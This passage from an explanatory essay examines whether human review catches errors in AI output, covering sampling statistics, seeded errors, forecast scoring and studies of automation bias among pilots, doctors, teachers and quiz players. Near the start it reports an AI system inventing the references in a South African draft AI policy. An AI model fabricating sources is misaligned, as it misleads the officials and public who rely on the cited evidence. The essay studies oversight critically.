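Outsiders found the errors within 16 days because the draft was public. Most machine-generated assessments go to a few readers in private, as the police report in Birmingham did, and no journalist will look up their references in time.

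False references make it hard to know which parts of a policy rest on evidence, though they don't make the policy wrong. Malatsi said that much of the content had met no significant challenge. A Business Day editorial observed that within a week hardly anyone cared which AI system had invented the sources, and that the blame had fallen on the minister. The department suspended two officials while it investigated and appointed a panel of seven experts to review the text and replace the flawed citations. It also began enforcing an internal policy on AI use, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*. The department first aimed to publish a new version in January 2027. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September Malatsi was promising a draft by March.

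### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

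He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, so they follow some bad advice and override some good advice. He also argues that if oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes it does, governments will adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable or too controversial. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to be watching, rather than on those who chose or built the system.

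A review that catches some errors can still leave a ministry worse off. Suppose the ministry's analysts make 60 errors in 1,000 judgements a year, and the tool makes 100. The ministry adopts the tool because it expects a reviewer to catch 60 of the tool's errors, leaving 40. The reviewer catches only 20, so the ministry acts on 80 wrong judgements instead of 60. If nobody had offered human review as a safeguard, the ministry would have kept its analysts and avoided the extra errors.

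A defender of review could blame the ministry's untested assumption. Hopkins makes a similar argument, saying he would return any risk assessment that listed "human review" without further explanation. The phrase leaves open what the reviewer can see, how he should verify it, and whether his approval still applies to the version people eventually use. Hopkins wants evidence that reviewers can catch realistic errors under normal working conditions. In the example, a trial with known errors would have revealed the 20% detection rate, and the ministry would have kept its analysts.

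Nominal review seems common enough to worry about. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations preparing for the AI Act often point to an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for a check, but not whether that person has ever rejected anything.

One weakness of the reply to Green is that staff can follow a detailed procedure in name only, just as they can a vague one. They can tick a box marked "sources checked" without opening a source. Whether a review procedure has been tested therefore matters more than whether it has been specified. The reply would also fail if well-designed trials kept finding that competent reviewers with enough time missed most errors, because Green would then be right about review in general and not only about bad versions of it.

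Green agrees with the defenders of tested review more than it first appears. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before it adopts the system. A ministry that measured its reviewer's detection rate in advance would have met the demand for evidence.

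A reviewer can't settle the first demand. Many people would object to a system that scored asylum seekers' honesty from their facial expressions, even if a diligent reviewer corrected most of its mistakes. The reviewer can reject a particular score but usually can't stop the agency from scoring faces.

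## What checking a sample can and cannot prove

The evidence Green wants from agencies usually has to come from a sample, because nobody has time to check everything. Suppose the official's ministry replaces her tool with a better one that writes 20,000 short judgements a year. A reviewer checks 300 of them against their sources and finds no errors. The result is encouraging, but the tool could still be making more than a hundred mistakes a year.

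### The rule of three

Let *p* be the tool's true error rate. Each randomly chosen judgement is right with probability 1 − *p*, so all 300 are right with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That probability is 0.2% for a tool that errs 2% of the time, just under 5% for one that errs 1% of the time, and 22% for one that errs 0.5% of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out error rates that would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time, so the ministry can say with 95% confidence that the tool gets fewer than about 1% of its judgements wrong.

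To find the limit for any sample size *n*, set the probability of a clean sample at 5% and take logarithms:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Some surgeons were then claiming that their keyhole operations caused no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with 60 trouble-free operations can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

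A limit of 1% still allows 200 errors among the ministry's 20,000 judgements. To show that the tool errs less than once in 10,000, the reviewer would need 30,000 clean outputs, which is more than the tool produces in a year. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Clean samples are especially weak evidence about rare failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur (2026) compares pairs of AI models in which one produces harmful output half as often as the other. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a test of 520 prompts will find no harmful output 59% of the time for the worse model and 77% of the time for the better one, so a clean result barely favours the better model. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the better model is about 14 times as likely to get a clean result. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size can certify a model against common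 harms but not against very rare ones.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer picked the outputs at random and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Vets often can't assume this, because they sample animals that live in herds. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1) × ρ

Here *b* is the number of animals from each herd, and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are, from 0 to 1. The ministry has the same problem if its 300 judgements come from 30 country reports with ten judgements each, because one outdated source can introduce errors throughout a report. With a ρ of 0.1, *D* is 1.9, so the 300 judgements contain about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%.

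The rule is too cautious when the limits for several steps are added together. If an assessment depends on three steps, each with a limit of 1%, the total is 3%, but all three are unlikely to be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this reason and proposes a different formula for comparing and combining risks.

### Errors the reviewer misses

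So far the reviewer has caught every error she looked at. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that proving a herd free of disease would require testing every animal with a perfect test. The ministry has no perfect test for errors either, so the reviewer's record can't prove that the assessments are free of them.

A reviewer's detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that she catches. The probability that an output is wrong and she notices is *p* × *d*, so the limit after a clean sample becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). With a detection rate of 60%, a clean sample of 300 outputs gives a limit of about 1.7%, the same as a clean sample of 180 checked by a reviewer who catches every error.

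| Detection rate | Limit after 300 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 500 |
| 44% | 2.3% | 680 |
| 20% | 5% | 1,500 |

The third row comes from a real test in *EduPanel* (2026). Researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and the experts who checked the ratings caught 44% of those errors.

A clean sample puts no limit on the error rate if nobody has measured what share of errors the reviewer catches, because the reviewer may be missing nearly all of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. When such a judge reports no errors, the true error rate could be anything until people independently check some of the outputs.

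Reviewers also reject outputs that are right. The experts who checked the teaching ratings objected to 10% of the correct ones. In a sample of 300, false rejections at that rate would produce about 30 apparent errors even if the tool had made none, so somebody has to recheck each rejection. If there is no time for that, the ministry can correct the total instead. Call the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects *f*. The share she rejects overall, *r*, is then:

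*r* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, which gives *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The reviewer who checked the official's 1,000 judgements against sources caught 70% of the wrong ones, mistakenly rejected 5% of the correct ones, and rejected 11.5% overall. The formula gives (11.5 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 10%, which is the tool's true error rate.

The correction works badly for poor reviewers. If this reviewer's rejection rate were one percentage point too high by chance, the estimate would be off by about 1.5 points. For a reviewer who catches 15% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones, the same error would put the estimate off by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. The formula also assumes that the reviewer performs as well on the whole set as on the cases used to test her. *On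 the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, including some of a kind missing from the test cases, and calls the assumption plausible but untested.

### Using seeded errors to estimate what is left

The ministry can measure a reviewer's detection rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs. Software engineers did the same with bugs in the 1970s. Seeding can also help keep reviewers attentive. Suppose a colleague inserts 50 mistakes into a batch of judgements without telling the reviewer where they are, and the reviewer finds 30 of them, along with 12 real errors.

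- Detection rate: 30 / 50 = 60%
- Real errors in the batch: 12 / 0.6 = 20
- Real errors she missed: 20 − 12 = 8

Someone must then remove the 20 seeded errors she missed before the batch goes to a reader.

The estimate of eight missed errors is rough. With only 50 seeded errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, which means she could have missed between about 5 and 14 real errors. A larger problem is that the estimate assumes the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If she caught 60% of the seeded errors but only 30% of the real ones, the batch contained 40 real errors and she missed 28.

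Seeded errors can easily be too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers to test AI review tools. His first set was too basic to be useful for comparing the tools. An office that had stopped there would have thought its checking was nearly perfect. After he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, the best tool caught 71 out of 100 and the worst caught 30.

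The tools together still missed seven errors, all of them omissions. For instance, Litvak had removed from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Human reviewers may miss omissions too. A reviewer who compares each sentence of the devaluation assessment with its source will find nothing wrong, even though the assessment leaves out the 51 countries that had low reserves and didn't devalue.

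Litvak doesn't know how closely his planted errors resemble those in ordinary papers. An office can make its planted errors more realistic by copying real mistakes that were found after an earlier review, but these won't include any kind of mistake that nobody has found.

A single detection rate may also be wrong for the errors that matter most. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that one AI tool caught 40.7% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. It caught about half of the numerical, mathematical and general errors but only 8.9% of the citation errors. If this tool checked 300 references and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on the share of false references would be about 2.5% using the overall detection rate, but 11% using the rate for citation errors.

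### Categories that the average hides

The same thing can happen with the tool's own error rate. The ministry's new tool might make 100 errors in 20,000 judgements, with 80 of them among the 400 judgements about countries with several exchange rates. It would then get one in five of those 400 wrong, but only 20 of the other 19,600.

Overall the tool is right 99.5% of the time, and a random sample of 300 judgements has a 22% chance of containing no errors. But only about six of those judgements will concern countries with several exchange rates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients, using the number of patients in the subgroup. Six is too few for this shortcut, but the full formula gives an upper limit of 39% on the error rate for these countries. The tool could therefore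 be wrong about them more than a third of the time, even though the ministry has truthfully told an official who relies on it that it errs less than 1% of the time overall.

The reviewer can divide her 300 checks in other ways. In a stratified sample, she draws a set number at random from each category. In a risk-based sample, she checks the outputs that seem most likely to be wrong.

| | Simple random | Stratified | Risk-based |
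|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements checked, several exchange rates | 6 | 60 | 300 |
| Judgements checked, all others | 294 | 240 | 0 |
| Errors in the sample, on average | 1.5 | 12 | 60 |
| Limit for the others if they look clean | 1% | 1.25% | None |

Risk-based sampling finds by far the most errors, so it is the best way to correct mistakes before anyone acts on them. But it can't show the tool's overall error rate. A manager who extrapolated from the 60 errors would conclude that the tool gets 20% of all outputs wrong, and one who saw only the corrected outputs might think the rest were fine.

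The usefulness of checking a sample also depends on knowing where the risk is. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in an American food-benefit programme. When the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could recognise, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI didn't flag, raised that number to 27.

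Stratifying gives more precise estimates than simple random sampling if the ministry chooses categories with very different error rates and little variation within each. If it hadn't thought of exchange rates, it might have stratified by continent and gained no precision. A sensible compromise is to use most of the checks where errors seem likely and keep some for a random sample of everything else.

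Even that may miss a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers draw inputs at random and keep recalculating an upper limit on the probability of a failure unlike any they have seen, until the limit is low enough. Unlike the rule of three, this calculation accounts for testers checking the results repeatedly. This matters because a reviewer who restarts the count after every error will eventually get 300 clean outputs in a row from almost any tool.

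### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Many offices don't check a sample and instead judge a tool by how its advice turns out. This misleads them when they see the outcome only in cases where someone acted.

In a made-up example, a tool examines 1,000 patients, 105 of whom have cancer. It recommends a biopsy for 100 patients, 60 of whom have cancer. The other 45 cancers are among the 900 patients it cleared. A doctor who follows every recommendation learns that 60% of the biopsies found cancer, but not that the tool missed 45 cases. If she distrusts the tool and biopsies only 50 of the 100 patients, she doesn't learn whether it was right about the other 50.

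In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model this situation mathematically. A person supervising a machine makes the best choice she can in each case and revises her opinion of the machine only when she acts and sees the result. Under some conditions she never decides whether the machine is better than she is, and keeps consulting it while regularly overruling it. She may also wrongly conclude that it is better. More experience doesn't necessarily help, because her own decisions determine what evidence she sees.

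Professionals who keep overruling a good system may therefore never have seen the evidence that would change their minds. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) gives this as an alternative to the explanation people often use, that such professionals dislike algorithms. The model shows that this can happen to a careful person, but it contains no data on real doctors, so it can't show how often it does.

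The remedy is to follow up some of the cases in which nobody acted. A hospital can look up two years later which of the 900 developed cancer, since it can't biopsy healthy people to check its software. A ministry that has investigated only the invoices its software flagged can also investigate 50 of the others, chosen at random. Currency forecasts are easier to check, because anyone can look up the exchange rate whether or not the ministry moved its deposits.

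### Scoring forecasts when events settle them

An official can't check whether a forecast is right on the day they read it. The ministry can still build a record by writing down each probability with a deadline and an exact definition of devaluation, then calculating a Brier score once the deadlines pass. As in validation, events from before the end of the model's training data don't count, so Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet.

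Metaculus also runs a seasonal competition, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems forecast the same events. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. They earned points for making accurate forecasts and for making them early. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours.

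An official who knows nothing about oil markets can understand this record. But it is evidence about Liang's bot, and her ministry's tool may use a different model with worse information. The questions covered four months, while she wants to know about the next year. The people in the competition also weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with a company that enters AI systems in the cup, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He still thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that AI systems had matched the best human forecasters on its own benchmark.

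A good score on such questions may not carry over to the ones that officials ask. The safety advisory group in Birmingham needed to compare what would happen if the visiting fans came with what would happen if they stayed away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect the systems to improve gradually. "If" questions are also harder to score, because only one of the two possibilities happens.

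A reliable track record also takes time to build. A tool that assigns 85% probability to its forecasts but is right only 70% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting at least 17 of its first 20 right, which would make it look as accurate as claimed or better. Those 20 forecasts may also provide less evidence than 20 independent ones. If a rise in American interest rates brings down ten currencies at once, a tool that predicted the rise will be credited with ten correct forecasts for one correct prediction.

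### Agreement when nothing settles the question

Some judgements can never be checked against an outcome. Nobody will find out for certain why a currency fell, or whether a patient would have recovered with better care. An organisation can instead ask several people to judge the same case independently, then compare their answers.

In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 doctors read 319 reports about patients who had done badly after leaving hospital and judged whether medical care had caused the problem. The strictest doctor blamed care in 7% of the cases and the most lenient in 68%. They never unanimously blamed care, and the median kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.26. When two doctors disagree about the cause of the same outcome, at least one is wrong, so a ministry that relied on any one of these doctors would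 have taken a considerable risk.

Forster and colleagues then estimated each doctor's accuracy without knowing the right answers. Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that care either did or didn't cause each problem, and that the doctors' mistakes are independent. It looks for the share of problems caused by care, and the accuracy of each doctor, that would best explain which doctors agreed with each other. By this estimate, care had caused 46% of the problems, and the doctors' detection rates ranged from 6% to 93%. If one average doctor blamed care, there was about a 77% chance that care was the cause. If three average doctors all did, the chance was about 98%.

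Those figures depend on the doctors not sharing the same mistake. If most of them wrongly blamed hospitals for a complication that nobody could have prevented, the analysis would count their view as correct and give a low score to the few who judged it correctly.

Reviewers may also disagree because they have different standards. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked 565 medical notes written by three commercial AI products against transcripts of the consultations. They used AI models as reviewers and had two doctors verify samples of the findings. In the main count, 31% of the notes contained at least one significant error. They then changed only the instructions to the reviewing models on a fifth of the notes. The models confirmed 9% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. The share of these notes judged to contain an error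 ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

Two offices that define an error differently could report very different error rates for the same tool, even if both counted correctly. Before the ministry compares reviewers or products, it needs a written definition of an error, with examples of cases that fall just inside and just outside it.

Reviewers should also answer before they see the tool's forecast, or they may agree only because each has followed it.

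## Complacency and automation bias among experts

The economist who checks the official's currency forecasts ought to catch more errors than a clerk would, because he can recognise a bad argument about reserves. But he can only recognise errors in forecasts he actually examines, and recognising one achieves nothing if he then defers to the tool. His detection rate is the product of three probabilities:

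*d* = P(examines) × P(recognises | examines) × P(overrules | recognises)

Suppose an expert properly examines 60% of a tool's wrong forecasts, recognises the error in 90% of those, and overrules the tool in 80% of the cases where he recognises an error. He catches 43% of the errors. A clerk who examines every forecast, recognises half the errors and overrules the tool on 90% of those catches 45%. Expertise mainly improves the chance of recognising an error in a forecast that has been examined. Studies of pilots, doctors and teachers suggest that even people who know their subject well can be unlikely to examine the tool's output properly or to overrule it when they recognise an error.

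### Attention and competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and traced both to attention. Complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. Someone who monitors a machine that works well finds nothing wrong each time she checks it, so her attention moves to the tasks that do need her. If she then misses an error, often nobody tells her, and the machine seems as reliable to her as before.

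They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. A reviewer may look at the evidence against the machine's output without taking it in. She can then make an error of omission, by doing nothing because the machine raised no alert, or an error of commission, by acting on its wrong advice. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. That last finding predates language models and may not always hold for them, since the French pupils did learn to question a chatbot's answers.

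Much of this account goes back to an experiment that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to step in when they noticed that the system had failed. They caught 82% of the failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but 33% when its reliability stayed constant. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so they weren't hard to see.

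Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested 25 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator and reported in 1998 that the pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that triggered no alert. When a false warning of an engine fire appeared, pilots shut the engine down even though other instruments showed it running normally. Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

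Some of the failures the pilots missed were minor, such as a radio frequency that hadn't loaded correctly, and 25 pilots are a small sample. But the false memories should worry any office that relies on a reviewer's word. A reviewer can sincerely but wrongly report that he checked a forecast against the central bank's accounts, which is another reason to have him record each source as he opens it.

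### Experience and wrong suggestions

Radiologists can accept a computer's wrong advice even though they have fewer distractions than pilots and their job is to examine the one image in front of them. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced readers of mammograms failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a study of doctors who read electrocardiograms. Compared with having no advice, they did better with correct advice and far worse with incorrect advice.

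In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether long experience protects radiologists. They had 27 of them grade 50 mammograms on the scale that radiologists use to record how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the average share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

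| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists correctly graded only 45.5% of the images with wrong suggestions, though this figure is rough because there were only five of them. Because nobody graded the same images without help, it is unclear how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

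Other studies give less reason to rely on experience. LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026) reports on a letter to *NEJM AI* in which Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda say that doctors with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable in the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. The trial had only 44 doctors, so any comparison by experience uses small groups. Ciccozzi and Branda also say that training in AI can make doctors less vigilant by making them feel competent, but the trial could not test this.

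Perhaps experience helps most when it comes from doing the same task. A radiologist who has read mammograms for 20 years has seen thousands of images like the one on her screen, while a general physician with as much experience may never have seen a case like the one the AI got wrong.

### Doctors with a failing AI

A machine that has worked well can stop doing so, for instance because the data changes or a component breaks. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but not that its advice would be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten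 and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the sound and rate their confidence first, and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can rely on the AI.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The AI was always wrong in the last ten and there were only two possible answers, so participants accepted its wrong advice 42% of the time. In those recordings, participants who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's verdict did worse (52% correct, close to chance) than those who saw the verdict first (65%).

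The people who judged first had examined every recording, and the accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly over the session. They lost accuracy after they saw the AI's answer, because they changed correct answers to wrong ones. So inattention doesn't fully explain this result. These participants failed at the last step in the formula, which is overruling the machine.

Their deference was more reasonable than it looks, at least early on. Take a doctor who is right 80% of the time on her own and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that the AI is right when they disagree is:

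(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 86%

She should switch, based on those figures. But the same figures also imply that she should expect to disagree with the AI on 22% of recordings. If the AI were always wrong, she would disagree with it on about 80%. The number of disagreements was therefore a strong sign that something had broken, even though no single disagreement proved it.

Few participants noticed that sign. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants in the group that judged first also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves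 instead of the AI.

The term "experts" fits these participants only loosely, since 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. The study found no effect of experience, but with so few experienced physicians it could easily have missed one. The researchers also paired the sounds in the last block with pictures from different recordings, as an extra clue that the system had failed. This mismatch probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy, because participants' first answers in that block were based on the same mismatched recordings and did not become less accurate. Real malfunctions may be subtler or intermittent, and doctors in a clinic can also examine the patient.

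Judging before seeing the AI's advice worked better in an experiment with trainee teachers. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that it made participants less likely to follow wrong advice about teaching plans. Each misleading recommendation was a written argument with one central mistake. A person who has already worked out her own reasons can compare them with an argument, whereas the doctors saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal".

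### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Participants in the heart-sound trial could check the AI only against what they heard themselves. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors better feedback by showing them the outcome of every decision, but most still didn't learn that the AI was wrong.

Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

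In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered if they received the drug and 20% if they didn't. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients in the "high" group and 56% of those in the "low" group. An average doctor therefore withheld it from about 13 patients in the "low" group, and six or seven fewer of them recovered than if they had all received it. The doctors afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. The correct rating was 50 for both.

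The drug in the second experiment did nothing. Among the patients of another 118 doctors, 70% recovered with it and 70% without it. From the doctors' average treatment rates one can work out roughly what a typical participant saw:

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 23 | 11 |
| Treated and recovered | 16 | 8 |
| Not treated | 7 | 19 |
| Not treated and recovered | 5 | 13 |
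| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows that about 70% of the treated patients recovered, as did about 70% of the untreated ones, which was all the evidence a doctor needed. But a doctor who remembers the recoveries and forgets the comparison has seen 16 successes in one group and 8 in the other, which seems to confirm the AI. The doctors created this misleading difference themselves by treating more of the patients who were supposed to respond.

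Part of the error in these ratings is unrelated to the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The AI accounts for the gap of about 20 points between the groups. That gap may have little to do with the word "AI", because an earlier version of the experiment produced the same pattern in members of the public without describing the classification as an AI's. In this task, medical training did not seem to protect people from being misled by a wrong label.

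Vinas and colleagues did not tell the doctors whether the AI had been tested, and many may have assumed that it had. General practitioners also learn to follow validated protocols, usually for good reason, and not to overturn them because of results from 60 patients. The participants came from an online panel and reported their own profession. The AI's label was the only information they had about a patient, so a doctor who resented the artificial task had little way to look for better evidence. The doctors' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, those who thought the AI reliable followed its labels no more closely than those who didn't.

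### Advice from a machine or from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that doctors in the trial in Pakistan might have followed the same bad advice if it had come from a colleague. Two experiments with professionals support this objection on the whole.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had physicians diagnose chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, yet wrong advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it had. Radiologists can evidently think poorly of a machine's advice and still be misled by it. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about this research, adds that designers can change how a system presents its advice, although nobody can regulate the advice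 physicians give one another.

The second experiment found that the label did matter, but only for one kind of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a pupil's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were right. In one version four were right, so the fair score was 8 and the given score was too harsh. In the other only one was right, so the fair score was 2 and the given score was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the score to a colleague or to an AI. The table shows how far the teachers' own scores ended up from the fair one, on average:

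| Given score of 5 | Colleague's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair score 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After statistical adjustment, the teachers who saw a harsh AI score gave scores 0.30 points further from the fair score than those who saw a harsh score from a colleague, a 22% larger gap. For lenient scores, the difference was small and could be due to chance. The teachers therefore deferred more to the AI than to a colleague when the score was too harsh, and pupils who deserved higher scores were marked down as a result.

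The AI label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' error. A teacher who left the score at 5 would have been three points off. Teachers who believed that a colleague had made the mistake were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off, even though the correct answers were marked in front of them. Some of that error may reflect different ideas of a fair score, since a teacher might give a struggling pupil more than 2.

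The data from Goulas and colleagues cast doubt on their view that teachers let the harsh AI scores stand because they considered the AI competent. Teachers rated the human grader's ability above the AI's in both versions, and gave those ratings only after choosing a score. Each teacher also reviewed just one exercise, for a charitable donation of 50 cents, and no real pupil's grade depended on it.

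### Good advice that experts reject

Experts also reject good advice. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right nine times out of ten, so participants would have scored 90% by accepting every verdict, but they scored 81%. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct verdicts, depending on how many of them caught its single error. The same participants later accepted many wrong verdicts, so they can't be described simply as trusting the AI too much or too little.

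*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the case against keeping doctors in the loop, which starts from the observation that they often dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their own first impressions. In Dratsch's mammogram study, the most experienced radiologists accepted correct suggestions about as well as the novices did. This counts against the possibility that clinical experience makes doctors more dismissive by making them more confident in their first impressions.

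The most detailed figures on rejected advice come from a quiz tournament. In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams, and each team drafted AI systems to play alongside it. On questions where teams could consult the AI systems, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

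| | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| Team before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI system on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team after seeing the AI answers | 81.7% |

The teams used the AI very well. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they could have. Teams started out wrong more often than right, so the difference is even larger when counting mistakes instead of comparing rates.

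When one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team kept its wrong answer 64.5% of the time. This matters more to a ministry than the averages do, because an economist who already expects a devaluation will find it easy to accept a tool that agrees with him, and may not change his mind even if a second tool correctly disagrees.

Several differences could explain why the quiz players did so much better than the doctors. The players worked in teams, wanted to win and had chosen the machines themselves. Nobody told them beforehand how accurate the systems were, so they had to find out by watching them play, whereas the doctors in the heart sound study had been told that theirs was 96% accurate. Clearer feedback probably helped as well, because a wrong quiz answer proves that the system made a mistake, while a patient may recover even after taking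 a useless drug. When the two systems disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

Like other readers, the players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question helped people abandon wrong answers. Gor and colleagues used AI systems built on models that are now old. They also had writers design questions that neither the players nor the AI could easily answer alone, which gave the players good reason to stay alert.

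### Endoscopists without their AI

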